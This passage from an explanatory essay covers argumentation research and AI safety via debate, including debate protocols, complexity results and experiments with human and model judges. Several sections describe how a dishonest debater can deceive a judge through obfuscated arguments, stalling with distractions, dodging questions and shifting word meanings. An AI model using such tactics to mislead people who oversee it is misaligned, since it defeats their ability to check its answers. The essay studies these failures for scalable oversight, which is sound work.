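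This result follows partly from the design. Every argument in the model is valid, so arguments eliminate false positions one by one but can never rule out the truth. People also make invalid arguments, which can make a true position look incoherent. Even valid arguments don't always bring agents together along the way. In *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, Felix Kopecky (2022) used a similar model and found that exchanging arguments could drive agents into opposing camps, depending on their strategies.

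The simulations suggest that when two people in a real debate agree after one argument, as Nora and Omar did, their agreement is weak evidence of truth. It is stronger evidence if they still agree after a long exchange that has connected the thesis to many of their other beliefs.

### Experiments with human groups

Psychologists have tested groups on problems with known answers. The best-known problem is the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could break it.

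David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of the task to 143 American undergraduates (*Collaborative Reasoning*, 1998). Nine percent of the 32 students who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six.

One explanation would be that a single member knew the answer and the rest followed. But if 9% of students can solve the task alone, only about 40% of such groups should contain even one solver:

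1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38 for groups of five, and 1 − 0.91⁶ ≈ 0.43 for groups of six

The groups did much better than that, so discussion probably helped some of them find an answer that no member had at the start. The calculation is rough because the 9% represents only three people.

In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that reasoning evolved to produce arguments that convince others and to evaluate the arguments others produce. If so, people should be biased and rather lazy when they argue for their own views, but more demanding when they listen to others. A person reasoning alone would then lack the demanding evaluation that people in a group that disagrees give each other's arguments.

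Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues later tested parts of this theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants solved reasoning problems and justified their answers. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, but one was their own. Among those who didn't notice the trick, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong.

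In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether people are persuaded by arguments or whether the most confident member of a group gets her way. They gave individuals written arguments against their answers, with nothing to indicate how confident the writer was. Many people with wrong answers switched to the right one, and hardly anybody switched to a wrong one. On problems like these, then, a change of mind after an argument is good evidence that the new answer is correct.

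The problems were unusually favourable to discussion, however, because each had an answer that anyone could recognise as right once it was explained, and everybody had all the information they needed. Groups do much worse when members hold different pieces of information, like the agents outside the shop. Researchers study this with "hidden profiles", in which each member's information favours the wrong option and only the combined information favours the right one. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information. The hidden-profile groups spent much of their time discussing what everybody already knew.

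The groups in these experiments also had no commitment stores, no fixed burden of proof and no duty to concede, so the results support discussion among people who disagree but don't test the rules of a dialogue game. Rules that made each member reveal what only that member knew might have helped the hidden-profile groups, but most of the dialogue games only make a player answer the other side's questions.

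### Does a search for truth need opponents?

Mercier and Sperber's theory favours giving the two sides of a question to different people, but not everyone thinks those people should be adversaries. In *A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method* (1983), Janice Moulton criticised philosophers for treating the defence of a claim against hostile opponents as the best form of reasoning. Trudy Govier answered in *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999) that people can avoid rudeness and hostility but not all opposition, since anyone who holds a view must think that people who deny it are mistaken. Her argument doesn't quite fit Blair's undecided investigator, who has no view for anyone to oppose.

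Catarina Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, finds cooperation even in mathematical proof, which looks like the strictest form of argument. She describes a proof as an exchange between a *prover*, who wants to establish that a conclusion follows from certain premises, and a *sceptic*. The sceptic grants the premises, asks why any unclear step follows, and looks for counterexamples, which are situations where the premises would be true and the conclusion false.

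She uses these roles to explain features of deduction that otherwise seem odd:

- A proof allows no exceptions, because the sceptic may bring up any counterexample.
- It proceeds in small steps, because the sceptic has to understand each one.
- Both can reason from premises they don't believe, because the sceptic has granted them for the sake of the argument.

Prover and sceptic have opposing tasks, but both want a proof that is correct and easy to follow. A sceptic who lets a bad step pass has done her job badly, even though the prover gets his conclusion. If she looks hard and finds no counterexample, she has done her job well, whereas in Lorenzen's games she would have lost. Mathematicians learn to anticipate the sceptic's questions, so they can answer them in a written proof with no sceptic present.

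Lumer denies that logic is a dialogue. He traces Lorenzen's games to a test that one person can do on paper, by systematically looking for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. To test whether *p* implies "if *q*, then *p*", you suppose that *p* is true and the conditional is false. The conditional is false only if *q* is true and *p* is false, but you have already supposed that *p* is true, so no counterexample exists. Lumer thinks that calling one column of the test the "opponent" adds nothing. His argument is convincing for tests in which the rules prescribe every step, but less so for a new proof in mathematics, where nobody has a set procedure for finding gaps and a second reader may see one that the author missed.

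Dutilh Novaes's sceptic would not have corrected Nora, because the sceptic grants the premises and examines only the steps. Omar needed to doubt a premise, and it isn't clear that a rule could have made him do it well. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared people who really disagreed with a group's majority to people told to act as if they did. The genuine dissenters led the others to produce more and better ideas.

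## Debate between AI systems before a judge

Telling Omar to play devil's advocate would probably have been a poor substitute for real doubt. But developers can train an AI system to find objections well by rewarding it for finding them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using this kind of training to supervise systems whose work people can't check.

Developers often train a system by having people rate its answers. People can do this even for some tasks they couldn't perform themselves, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. But they can't tell whether a strong Go program has found the best move, or whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct. If they rate such answers anyway, they reward whatever looks right to them. Researchers call this the problem of *scalable oversight*.

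A second system could point out flaws in the first one's answer, but a person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real. The first system therefore needs a chance to reply, and the second needs a chance to answer that reply. Irving and colleagues turned this exchange into a game.

### The game and its central claim

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
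3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so the game is *zero-sum*.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AI systems called Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns, without going through every reason for and against each place. Alice can't answer Bob by proposing Hawaii, because if she gives up Alaska she admits that Bali was a sufficient reply to it.

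The debates train the systems. Alice and Bob can be copies of one system that improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, its developers can use its answers without running a debate. An occasional wrong verdict does little harm as long as honest answers win often enough to make honesty the best strategy.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose Alice and Bob can see a photograph of a cat but the judge can't, and each debater may show the judge one pixel. Bob says the photograph shows a dog. Alice says a small patch in the middle is the cat's green eye, so Bob has to say it is something else, perhaps a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green just above or below the patch. Bob has to defend each lie with another, until they disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it.

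The claim behind debate is that a debater wins more often with a true answer than with a false one. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. They also worry that judges may believe whatever they already wanted to hear, and that training a system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

### What a judge could decide in principle

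The theoretical argument for debate is that a judge who follows one line of it can settle questions far too large to check directly. For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 12 primes from 0 to 31, when there are 11. In each round, she splits the disputed range in half and says how many primes each half contains. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice on the lower half | Alice on the upper half | Bob disputes |
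|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–31, with 12 primes | 0–15 has 6 | 16–31 has 6 | The upper half |
| 2 | 16–31, with 6 primes | 16–23 has 3 | 24–31 has 3 | The upper half |
| 3 | 24–31, with 3 primes | 24–27 has 1 | 28–31 has 2 | The lower half |
| 4 | 24–27, with 1 prime | 24–25 has 0 | 26–27 has 1 | The upper half |
| 5 | 26–27, with 1 prime | 26 is not prime | 27 is prime | The upper half |

The judge sees that 27 is 3 × 9, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but her two counts must add up to the wrong total she is defending, so at least one of them is always wrong. If she had said 11 at the start, she could have defended every half Bob picked.

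The judge only has to check some sums and one number. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about all numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100 rounds. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2⁵⁰ (a million billion) steps.

Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them:

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial* time. The number of steps may grow like the square or cube of the length of the question, for example, but may not double with every extra digit.
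- **NP** contains the problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes much longer.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes is a PSPACE problem because a computer can go through the numbers one by one and remember only the current number and the total so far.

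To connect these classes with debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program *H* that runs in polynomial time. On its own, *H* can answer questions in P. If one AI system supplies a statement *x* for *H* to check, they can together answer questions in NP. If Bob may reply with *y*, Alice wins when she has a statement that survives every reply:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

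Here *q* is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Further turns add more pairs of ∃ and ∀. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom perfect play in the debate leads to the right answer.

As in Lorenzen's games, the guarantee assumes perfect play, so winning a single game doesn't prove an answer true. If Bob had picked the wrong half in round 3, Alice would have won with a false answer. Irving and colleagues argue that strong players choose their best line of argument, so a single debate between them is evidence about all the lines they didn't take.

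The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### How AI debate compares with persuasion dialogue

| Feature | Persuasion dialogue | AI debate as proposed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be persuaded | The other party | The judge |
| Commitments | A store for each party, updated after every move | No store, but each debater must stand by its opening answer |
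| Retraction | Often allowed, at a price | A debater that switches arguments loses |
| Concession | Gives the other side premises, and ends the dialogue if it covers the thesis | Earns nothing, though a debater with no reply left may resign |
| Burden of proof | Falls on a party whose assertion the other side challenges | No fixed rule, so the judge decides what an unanswered point is worth |
| Ending | One party concedes or retracts the thesis, or the turns run out | The debaters reach the limit or one resigns, and the judge picks a winner |

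With a judge, AI debate is closer to what Prakken calls conflict resolution, in which a party can lose without giving in. This makes stubbornness much less useful. Without a judge, Olga could avoid defeat by asking "why?" forever, but a judge can decide when enough has been said. But the zero-sum reward removes the reason to concede a good point, so some later protocols reward concessions.

The two kinds of exchange also differ in whether a player must answer every argument. In PPD a player must respond to everything the other side has just said. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by refuting a single argument, even if the other side gave several, because a debate that follows up every argument becomes too long to judge. They admit that judges may find this strange. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still want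 to side with Bob.

The likeness between the two traditions doesn't mean that one came from the other. Irving and colleagues drew on complexity theory and game-playing programs, and cited no argumentation theory. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) and *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory of AI debate, also without citing argumentation theory.

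Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, did look at the older field. They call the language of Prakken's 2006 survey "particularly suitable for our purposes". They find the literature on *argumentation frameworks* "less relevant". These frameworks, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, represent arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them, and determine which arguments survive. Kovařík and Carey give two reasons:

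- the frameworks focus on reasoning in which people can retract claims;
- they take the arguments and their structure as given, whereas Kovařík and Carey want to know how arguments relate to the world.

The second reason is better. A framework can show that an argument survives every attack made against it, but Nora's argument about Sydney would also have survived, because Omar never attacked it.

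In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) cite Dung and Prakken as a source of small checks that a person can use to test an AI system's argument. They add that this work does not settle when a claim has passed enough checks to be accepted. Their own protocol uses one AI system and no debate. On this evidence, argumentation theory has had very little influence on work on AI debate.

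### How a debate can fail without a single lie

Kovařík and Carey also built a simple model in which nobody can lie. The world consists of a list of features, and each debater may reveal one feature per turn. The judge updates her beliefs correctly on what she sees, except that she treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it.

A debate leads to the truth if the honest debater has at least one turn for each feature the answer depends on, because that debater can then reveal all of them. If there is even one more feature than turns, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

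The first kind is unfair to one side. Suppose an aircraft is safe only if it passed five inspections, each as likely to fail as to pass, and it did pass all five. The honest debater has three turns and uses them to reveal three passes. The other debater brings up irrelevant details, such as the seats. The judge still doesn't know the results of two inspections, so he puts the chance that the aircraft is safe at ½ × ½, or 25%, and sides with the wrong debater.

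In the second kind, every piece of evidence reverses the verdict. For example, if the question is whether an odd or even number of switches are on, each newly revealed switch that is on changes the answer, so the judge may favour whoever spoke last.

In the third, one side can stall with distractions. For example, one debater points out that a warning light is on, and the other has to spend a turn explaining that the light is faulty. If the staller raises enough such points, the honest debater runs out of turns. This resembles Prakken's filibustering, except that the staller needs real facts and can't just keep asking "why".

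Developers can test for some of these failures by changing which system speaks first. If the order makes a big difference to the reward, the debate is probably not a reliable way to find the truth.

Debaters in this model can't make general claims such as "the brown patch is the dog's ear", which later evidence could contradict. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are critical to the success of debate, because they force a liar to keep a growing story consistent. Modelling these claims would require rules for updating commitments, like those Prakken describes. A small experiment by Irving and colleagues, using images of handwritten digits, gave some evidence that commitments help. The honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false answer in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

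### Cross-examination

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of the proposal with people in place of the AI systems. Debaters who understood physics argued over physics problems in front of judges who didn't, and one debater in each pair had to defend a wrong answer. In free conversation the dishonest debaters did well. They called awkward questions ambiguous and asked new ones instead. If they spoke first, they could also set out a misleading way to think about the problem and then fill in the details with true statements.

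The team therefore imposed more structure. Both debaters had to submit an answer and the smaller claims supporting it at the same time. Each could then object to particular claims, and the debate moved on to one of those objections. This made dodging harder, but dishonest debaters could still shift the meaning of a word.

Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the opponent disputes the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each list is defensible on its own, but together they count 5 twice.

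A commitment store wouldn't catch this, because it records the words "between 0 and 5" but not what the speaker meant by them. Barnes and colleagues added *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question an earlier version of the opponent. That version has no information about which count is in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer when asked whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5. If its answer conflicts with what the opponent says later, the questioner can show the judge the contradiction. If the answers agree, the questioner can attack the count that needs the other meaning. Developers can easily do this with an AI system by running another copy of the same model without the later messages.

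Prakken gives a courtroom example of the same tactic. A witness says that the suspect was at home with him that day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, and then whether it was during the summer holiday. The prosecutor waits until the witness has said yes to both before asking whether students aren't all away in the summer. The trap works because the witness commits himself before he sees where the questions lead. A clever witness might guess, but the earlier copy of a debater has much less information to guess from.

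Cross-examination also enlarges the class of problems that debate can solve in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. For problems in NEXP, a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check, but the proof may be exponentially long. A judge could not read such a proof, but can question separate copies of a debater about parts of it and check whether their answers describe the same proof.

### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

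Cross-examination doesn't help if the dishonest debater is consistent and the honest one can't find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes, illustrates the problem. A computer can quickly prove that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find factors this large. Suppose a debater argues that RSA-2048 is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't be sure which one to attack without knowing something about the factors, which it can't compute.

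Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why factors are hard to find. But as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build a less conspicuous argument of this kind for every physics problem they had studied.

A calculation shows how little a judge learns in such a case. Suppose the argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. If they halve the disputed part in each round, they reach a single step after ten rounds. The honest debater has to guess the right half each time, and succeeds in

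(½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

of debates. The judge could instead check 20 steps at random, but would find the error only about 2% of the time. If she was undecided between a sound argument and one with a single error, and all 20 steps turn out to be correct, her confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to 50.5%:

1 / (1 + 1,004/1,024) ≈ 0.505

The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be equally long. The number of errors matters more. If an argument of this length could be wrong only when at least 100 of its steps were false, she would have at most a 13% chance of finding 20 correct steps in a row in a bad argument. Finding them should therefore raise her confidence to at least 89%. This is why Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough to hold despite a few errors.

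Krabbe's rule of external stability adjustment has the same weakness. If Olga has good evidence that Peter's conclusion is false but doesn't know which of his 1,024 premises is false, the rule requires her to reject one arbitrarily or concede the conclusion.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out every step of her computation. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Bob then names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. Bob can't get stuck as before, because he can go through all the steps himself in about the time Alice took to write them.

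The protocol is called *doubly-efficient* because it limits the work required of both the honest debater and the judge. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large *T* is. A person could therefore supervise the drafting of a very long contract by ruling on a few disputed sentences.

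Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version of their result for judges who, like people, don't always give the same answer. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to her prediction.

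This version needs a further assumption, because many small changes in judgement could add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this risk with a number *K*. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most about *K* points. The number of judgements grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is 1,000 for a computation of a million steps. The constants in the published protocol are also so large that, even with *K* = 1, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million ratings. The result shows that the number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the argument, but a usable protocol would need far smaller constants.

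A more basic limit is that Alice has to write out a complete argument that a person could check, given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be impossible even when an AI system's own reasoning is short, because the version that people can follow may be vastly longer. Recursive debates, like the one about primes, avoid writing out the whole argument by expanding only the part in dispute, but these are the debates in which obfuscation occurs.

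The proofs also define truth by human judgement. Zhang and colleagues point this out about such analyses and contrast it with their own model, in which a person can get a check wrong. If the judge ruling on a disputed fact is as sure about Sydney as Nora and Omar were, Sydney counts as the right answer under the theorem.

### Letting the critic doubt every step a little

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to recursive debate and changed what the critic has to do. Alice, the *prover*, gives an answer, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely it is to be right. The less likely he thinks it is, the smaller her initial reward. Each round then goes as follows:

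1. Alice splits the claim under discussion into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

In the earlier rounds, the protocol compares Bob's probability for a claim with the probabilities he gives to its parts. In the last round, a human judges whether the claim is true. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly said whether his probability was too high or too low, and loses if she was wrong.

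In the earlier argument with one false step among 1,024, suppose Alice splits each claim into four. Bob can't tell which of the four contains the error, so he gives each a ¼ probability of being false. Alice can't tell either, so she probably picks a true one, and Bob's estimate is off by only ¼. If she splits that claim again, he is off by 1/16, and after five rounds he is off by only 1/1,024, which gains her almost nothing.

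The protocol in effect reverses the burden of proof. In the debate about primes, Bob had to find the flaw in Alice's argument and lost if he couldn't. Under this protocol, Alice has to find the flaw in Bob's probabilities, and Bob wins if neither can find one. He can also say that he doubts each premise slightly and the conclusion a lot, which Olga had no way to say under Krabbe's rule.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this protocol, an honest Bob does well on average against a dishonest Alice, even when she obfuscates, and needs only moderately more computing power than she does. They also prove that an honest Alice can get a positive reward against any Bob, but only if she can answer every smaller question herself and her argument is *stable*. In 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

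An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. In the corrected definition, if each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have a chance of at most ρ × ε, where ρ should be small. Suppose 800 of 1,200 studies find that a drug works. At least 200 of the 800 would have to be wrong before they lost their majority. On average at most 800ε of them are wrong, so the chance that 200 or more are wrong is at most

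800ε / 200 = 4ε

and ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. Now compare a proof with 800 steps, all of which have to be correct. With the same 1% doubt about each step, the errors could be spread so that the proof is certain to contain one.

The protocol therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence, and works badly for long arguments in which every step matters. An honest Alice can lose with a correct proof of the second kind unless she finds a more robust argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such a proof from an obfuscated one, and they would rather reject a true claim than accept a false one.

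Alice also has to split each claim into only a few parts, because the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. That factor is about 4,000 for four parts and a billion for ten.

### How much of a debate the judge has to read

In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits that is always enough for a judge to reach the right verdict, counting the bits read from both the question and the debate.

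Their main method again has Alice write out a whole computation, this time as a circuit of simple gates that each combine two bits. Bob names a gate where he says she made a mistake. The judge reads the number of that gate, its two inputs and its output. If the circuit has *m* gates, the total is

log₂ *m* + 3

which comes to 23 bits for a million gates. A circuit with a billion billion gates would need only 63.

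In a debate, the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by letting the computer use a fixed hint of polynomial size for each length of question. So if debate can solve a problem efficiently, the judge needs to read very little to decide it. She can't do much better than this when the answer depends on every bit of the question, because she must then read at least log₂ *n* bits. Choosing at random which bits to read lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

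Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries. Twenty is the minimum when every bit matters. Harder problems may need several times as many, which is still very few.

These results count only the judge's work. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty gate and obfuscation can't arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters have limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way. A sentence also takes much more work to check than a bit. A judge can check a gate by looking at three bits, but to rule on a disputed clause in a contract, she may have to read the definitions it relies on and several other clauses.

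## Experiments on whether AI debate leads judges to the truth

Researchers test AI debate with questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and the researchers count how often the judge picks the right answer. A judge who guessed would be right about half the time.

The debaters also have to know more than the judge, because they stand in for future AI systems that know more than people. Some researchers arrange this by hiding information from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters had read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software certified as genuine. Other researchers hide nothing and instead use a stronger model for the debaters than for the judge.

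To find out whether debate helps, researchers compare how well judges do after a debate with how well they do alone and after a *consultancy*. In a consultancy, a single expert argues for one of the two answers, and the judge may question the expert. The expert's assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a system can learn to sound right even when it is wrong.

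Consultancy may be too weak a baseline for debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that a consultant required to defend wrong answers helps the judge less than one that argues for the answer it believes. They therefore let their consultant choose which answer to defend, a setup they call open consultancy.

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to comparing accuracy at all. They think the important question is how much better an honest system does than a dishonest one. Suppose a judge believes a consultant 80% of the time when it is honest and 60% of the time when it lies. The judge is then right in 80% of the honest sessions and 40% of the dishonest ones, or 60% overall. In a debate with the same accuracy, the honest debater wins 60% of the time and the dishonest one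 40%. Their measure takes the difference between the logarithms:

- consultancy: ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 ≈ 0.29
- debate: ln 0.6 − ln 0.4 ≈ 0.41

The debate rewards honesty more, although the judge is right equally often. Most experiments report only the judge's accuracy, so they may understate the advantage of debate for training honest systems.

### Results up to 2024

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for and against answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. Debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

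Michael and colleagues used longer debates and better debaters. They recruited 19 people, including 12 from New York University's debate team, to take turns as debaters and judges. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to end the debate. The researchers also ran the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy in debate | Judge's accuracy in consultancy |
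|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 debates) | 74% (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 debates) | 80% (76 consultancies) |

The difference between the two human conditions has a *p*-value of 0.04, meaning that if debate and consultancy were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The calculation treats the sessions as independent, but they weren't entirely, because the same people took part in many of them and some questions came up more than once.

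GPT-4's debates didn't help judges, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants, by contrast, fooled their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues expected debate to become more useful as AI systems got better at arguing and deceiving.

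They also scored each judge with the formula

*S* = log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stops at once and says 50–50 scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges in the other three conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24. They picked the right answer far more often than a coin would, yet scored worse because they spent extra rounds and were sometimes very confident in a wrong answer.

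Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of story. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% without debate. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate.

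But the judges in both experiments couldn't see the story. An honest debater could win by quoting the passage that settled the question, so the debate may have helped by supplying evidence rather than by exposing bad reasoning. Elasky and colleagues report that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, added questions in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On these questions, judges who saw a debate were not consistently more accurate than judges who answered alone. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. There is therefore good evidence that debate helps judges get hidden facts from experts, but these experiments give less support to the original hope that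 it would help them recognize bad arguments.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

The judges of the story debates had no opinion beforehand, but people who judge real questions often do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured those opinions first. They analysed judgments from 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each person in the main debate condition went through four steps:

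1. They chose between two general statements, for example that engineers have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one.
2. They chose between two specific statements and said how confident they were. One said that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other said that it paid for research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.
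3. They read a three-round debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the specific statements.
4. They chose between the specific statements again.

In the consultancy condition, people questioned a single copy of the same model instead. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with the wrong general belief. In three other conditions, people read a debate and then either answered a question on a related subject, discussed the debate with other people, or discussed it with two language models. The table shows accuracy for these conditions before any discussion. The *p*-values are corrected for the number of comparisons.

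| What people did | Number | Right before | Right after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

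Of the 92 people in the first row, 19 changed from a wrong answer to a right one and only 4 changed the other way. This is good evidence that reading the debate moved people towards the truth, but weaker evidence that they ended up doing better than guessing. The group happened to start well below 50% and finished with 53 right answers. If 92 people tossed coins, they would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time.

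The two discussion groups strengthen the case, because their members also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone. Together with the first group, they make 324 people, of whom 157 (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) afterwards. 58 people corrected a mistake and 25 abandoned a right answer, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The combined gain of about ten percentage points is probably a better estimate of the effect than the sixteen points in the first row.

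Whether debate beats consultancy is less certain. Final accuracy was 57.6% among the 92 people in the debate group and 48.8% among the 80 in the consultancy group, and chance would produce a gap that large more than one time in five. But consultancy had the worrying effect of making people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after they questioned the consultant. Debate mostly avoided this problem, because confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too.

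Debate helped people who began with the wrong general belief more than those who began with the right one. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among the 45 people in the first group, and from 62% to 70% among the 47 in the second. Neither change is statistically significant on its own. Even with debate, the first group was wrong more often than right, so a developer who collected only their verdicts would reward the wrong answer more often than the right one.

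Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because people did about as well on a new question as on the one they had read about. For example, someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could use this to answer a question about a later crash. But the uncertainty range for that comparison is wide, from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a large loss of the benefit.

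#### Familiar subjects and trust in the machine

Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had already studied the role of prior beliefs in judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They compared people who held mainstream views with sceptics, and found that debate helped more than consultancy. Carro and colleagues found larger gains among people, but their judges started from lower accuracy and so had more room to improve.

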